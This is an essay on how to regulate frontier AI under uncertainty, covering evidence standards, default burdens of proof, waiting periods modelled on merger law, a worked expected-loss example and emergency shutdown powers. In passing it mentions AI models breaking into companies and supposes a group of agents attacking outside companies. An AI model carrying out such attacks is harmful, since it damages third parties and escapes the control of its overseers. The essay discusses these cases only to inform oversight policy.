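Policymakers can make things worse by acting on weak evidence, but waiting for better evidence can leave people exposed to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before acting favours inaction. Researchers find familiar, easily measured harms first, so a high standard of proof leads policymakers to neglect unfamiliar ones. Companies also choose which of their own results to publish, and without regulation they have little reason to release the rest.

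Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess and report risks. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and think people can remain in control of it without drastic policies. If they are right, strict measures meant for superintelligence would make the actual problems, such as inequality, much worse. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that rules written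 for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out newcomers.

History offers support both for acting early and for waiting for more evidence. Tobacco shows how much harm delay can do, but Casper and colleagues chose their examples from cases in which the warnings proved right. By contrast, American law required a cancer warning on products containing saccharin from 1977 until 2000, when further research had shown that the tumours found in rats were not a good guide to human risk.

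There is also some evidence that regulation can strengthen large firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that concentration among suppliers of website technology rose by 17 percent in the week after the European Union's privacy law took effect. Most of the increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it persisted in advertising. A rule for frontier developers might affect competition less, because few small companies could afford to train frontier models anyway.

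The record on AI is mixed too. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said AI policy must rest on empirical evidence. Models have since broken into several companies, but they haven't caused the mass casualties the bill was meant to prevent. Amodei thinks legislation written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the main risks. He supported transparency laws first and called for binding safety tests once he thought the dangers had become clear.

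The two sides are closer on whether to wait for evidence than their slogans suggest. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which Casper and colleagues criticise, calls for strong evidence only when a policy is "highly committal". A 14-day wait is a substantive rule, but a much smaller commitment than a 90-day legal wait. A legislature could therefore require developers now to report on their use of AI in research, and use evidence from Anthropic's trial to decide later whether to require the 90-day wait.

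### Defaults and the burden of proof

Some rule always applies while the parties argue. This is the default, and it determines who has to change other people's minds.

| | Go on unless shown dangerous | Wait unless shown safe |
|---|---|---|
| Who must produce evidence | Regulators and critics | The developer |
| Who benefits if the evidence is unclear | The developer | People who want delay, and rivals |
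| Likely mistake | Using a dangerous model | Holding back a harmless one |
| Who bears the cost of the mistake | Anyone the model harms | The developer and people who would have benefited |

The first default can make it very hard to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not met the law's demanding standard. Medicines follow the second default, and Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. *Regulating AI* describes a stricter version of the precautionary principle, in which promoters of a technology must also show that its benefits justify its spread.

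The default matters most when tests give no clear answer. Suppose this happens with 40 percent of new models, and 10 percent of those are dangerous. Suppose also that using a dangerous model loses 100 points and holding back a harmless one loses 5. Using these models by default then loses an average of 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 4 points per new model, while holding them back loses 0.4 × 0.9 × 5 = 1.8.

If only 1 percent of the doubtful models are dangerous, going on loses 0.4 points and waiting loses about 2. The two defaults lose the same number of points when the dangerous share, p, satisfies 100p = 5(1 − p), or about 4.8 percent. Two estimates of p lead to different defaults only if they fall on opposite sides of that figure.

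American developers currently continue unless someone has the power and evidence to stop them. Anthropic's rule reverses this default for 14 days, and OpenAI's proposed thresholds would reverse it until a developer meets the safeguard condition.

American merger law offers a useful compromise. Companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the companies generally can't complete the deal until 30 days after they have supplied it. They may then go ahead unless the government gets a court order blocking the merger.

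A waiting rule could work the same way. The developer could use its model after 14 days unless an independent evaluator objected, but missing records would extend the wait. Withholding evidence would therefore delay the developer, and critics could not block use forever just by asking for more evidence.

### When to act before finishing the procedure

1. Could the harm be serious and impossible to reverse?
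2. Could it happen before the parties finish the procedure?
3. Is there a measure that would probably reduce the danger?
4. Would that measure do little damage if the danger turned out to be unreal?

If all four answers are yes, the decision-maker should adopt a simple rule now and continue the procedure while the rule is in force. If only the last answer is no, an emergency power may be justified, but it should cover a narrow danger and expire unless someone renews it. Otherwise, the parties should use the full procedure or a shorter version. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also suggest checking that a measure doesn't put cautious developers at a disadvantage or create powers that others are likely to misuse.

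An emergency power also needs someone willing to use it. The FRONTIER Act would create an authority to order emergency shutdowns and put a Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that if this official had no interest in enforcing the law, nobody else could, including the states. Congress could reduce that risk by giving a second body the power to act when the official doesn't.

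A 14-day wait passes the test if safety research during the wait has a reasonable chance of finding dangerous faults. If a group of agents is attacking outside companies, the developer should stop them immediately and investigate afterwards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the permanent ban on superintelligent AI proposed by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders. That ban is too large a commitment to make through a shortcut. Aaron Scher could reply that without the shortcut, a ban might come too late. If the danger seemed that close, Congress could order a temporary halt while it considered the permanent ban.
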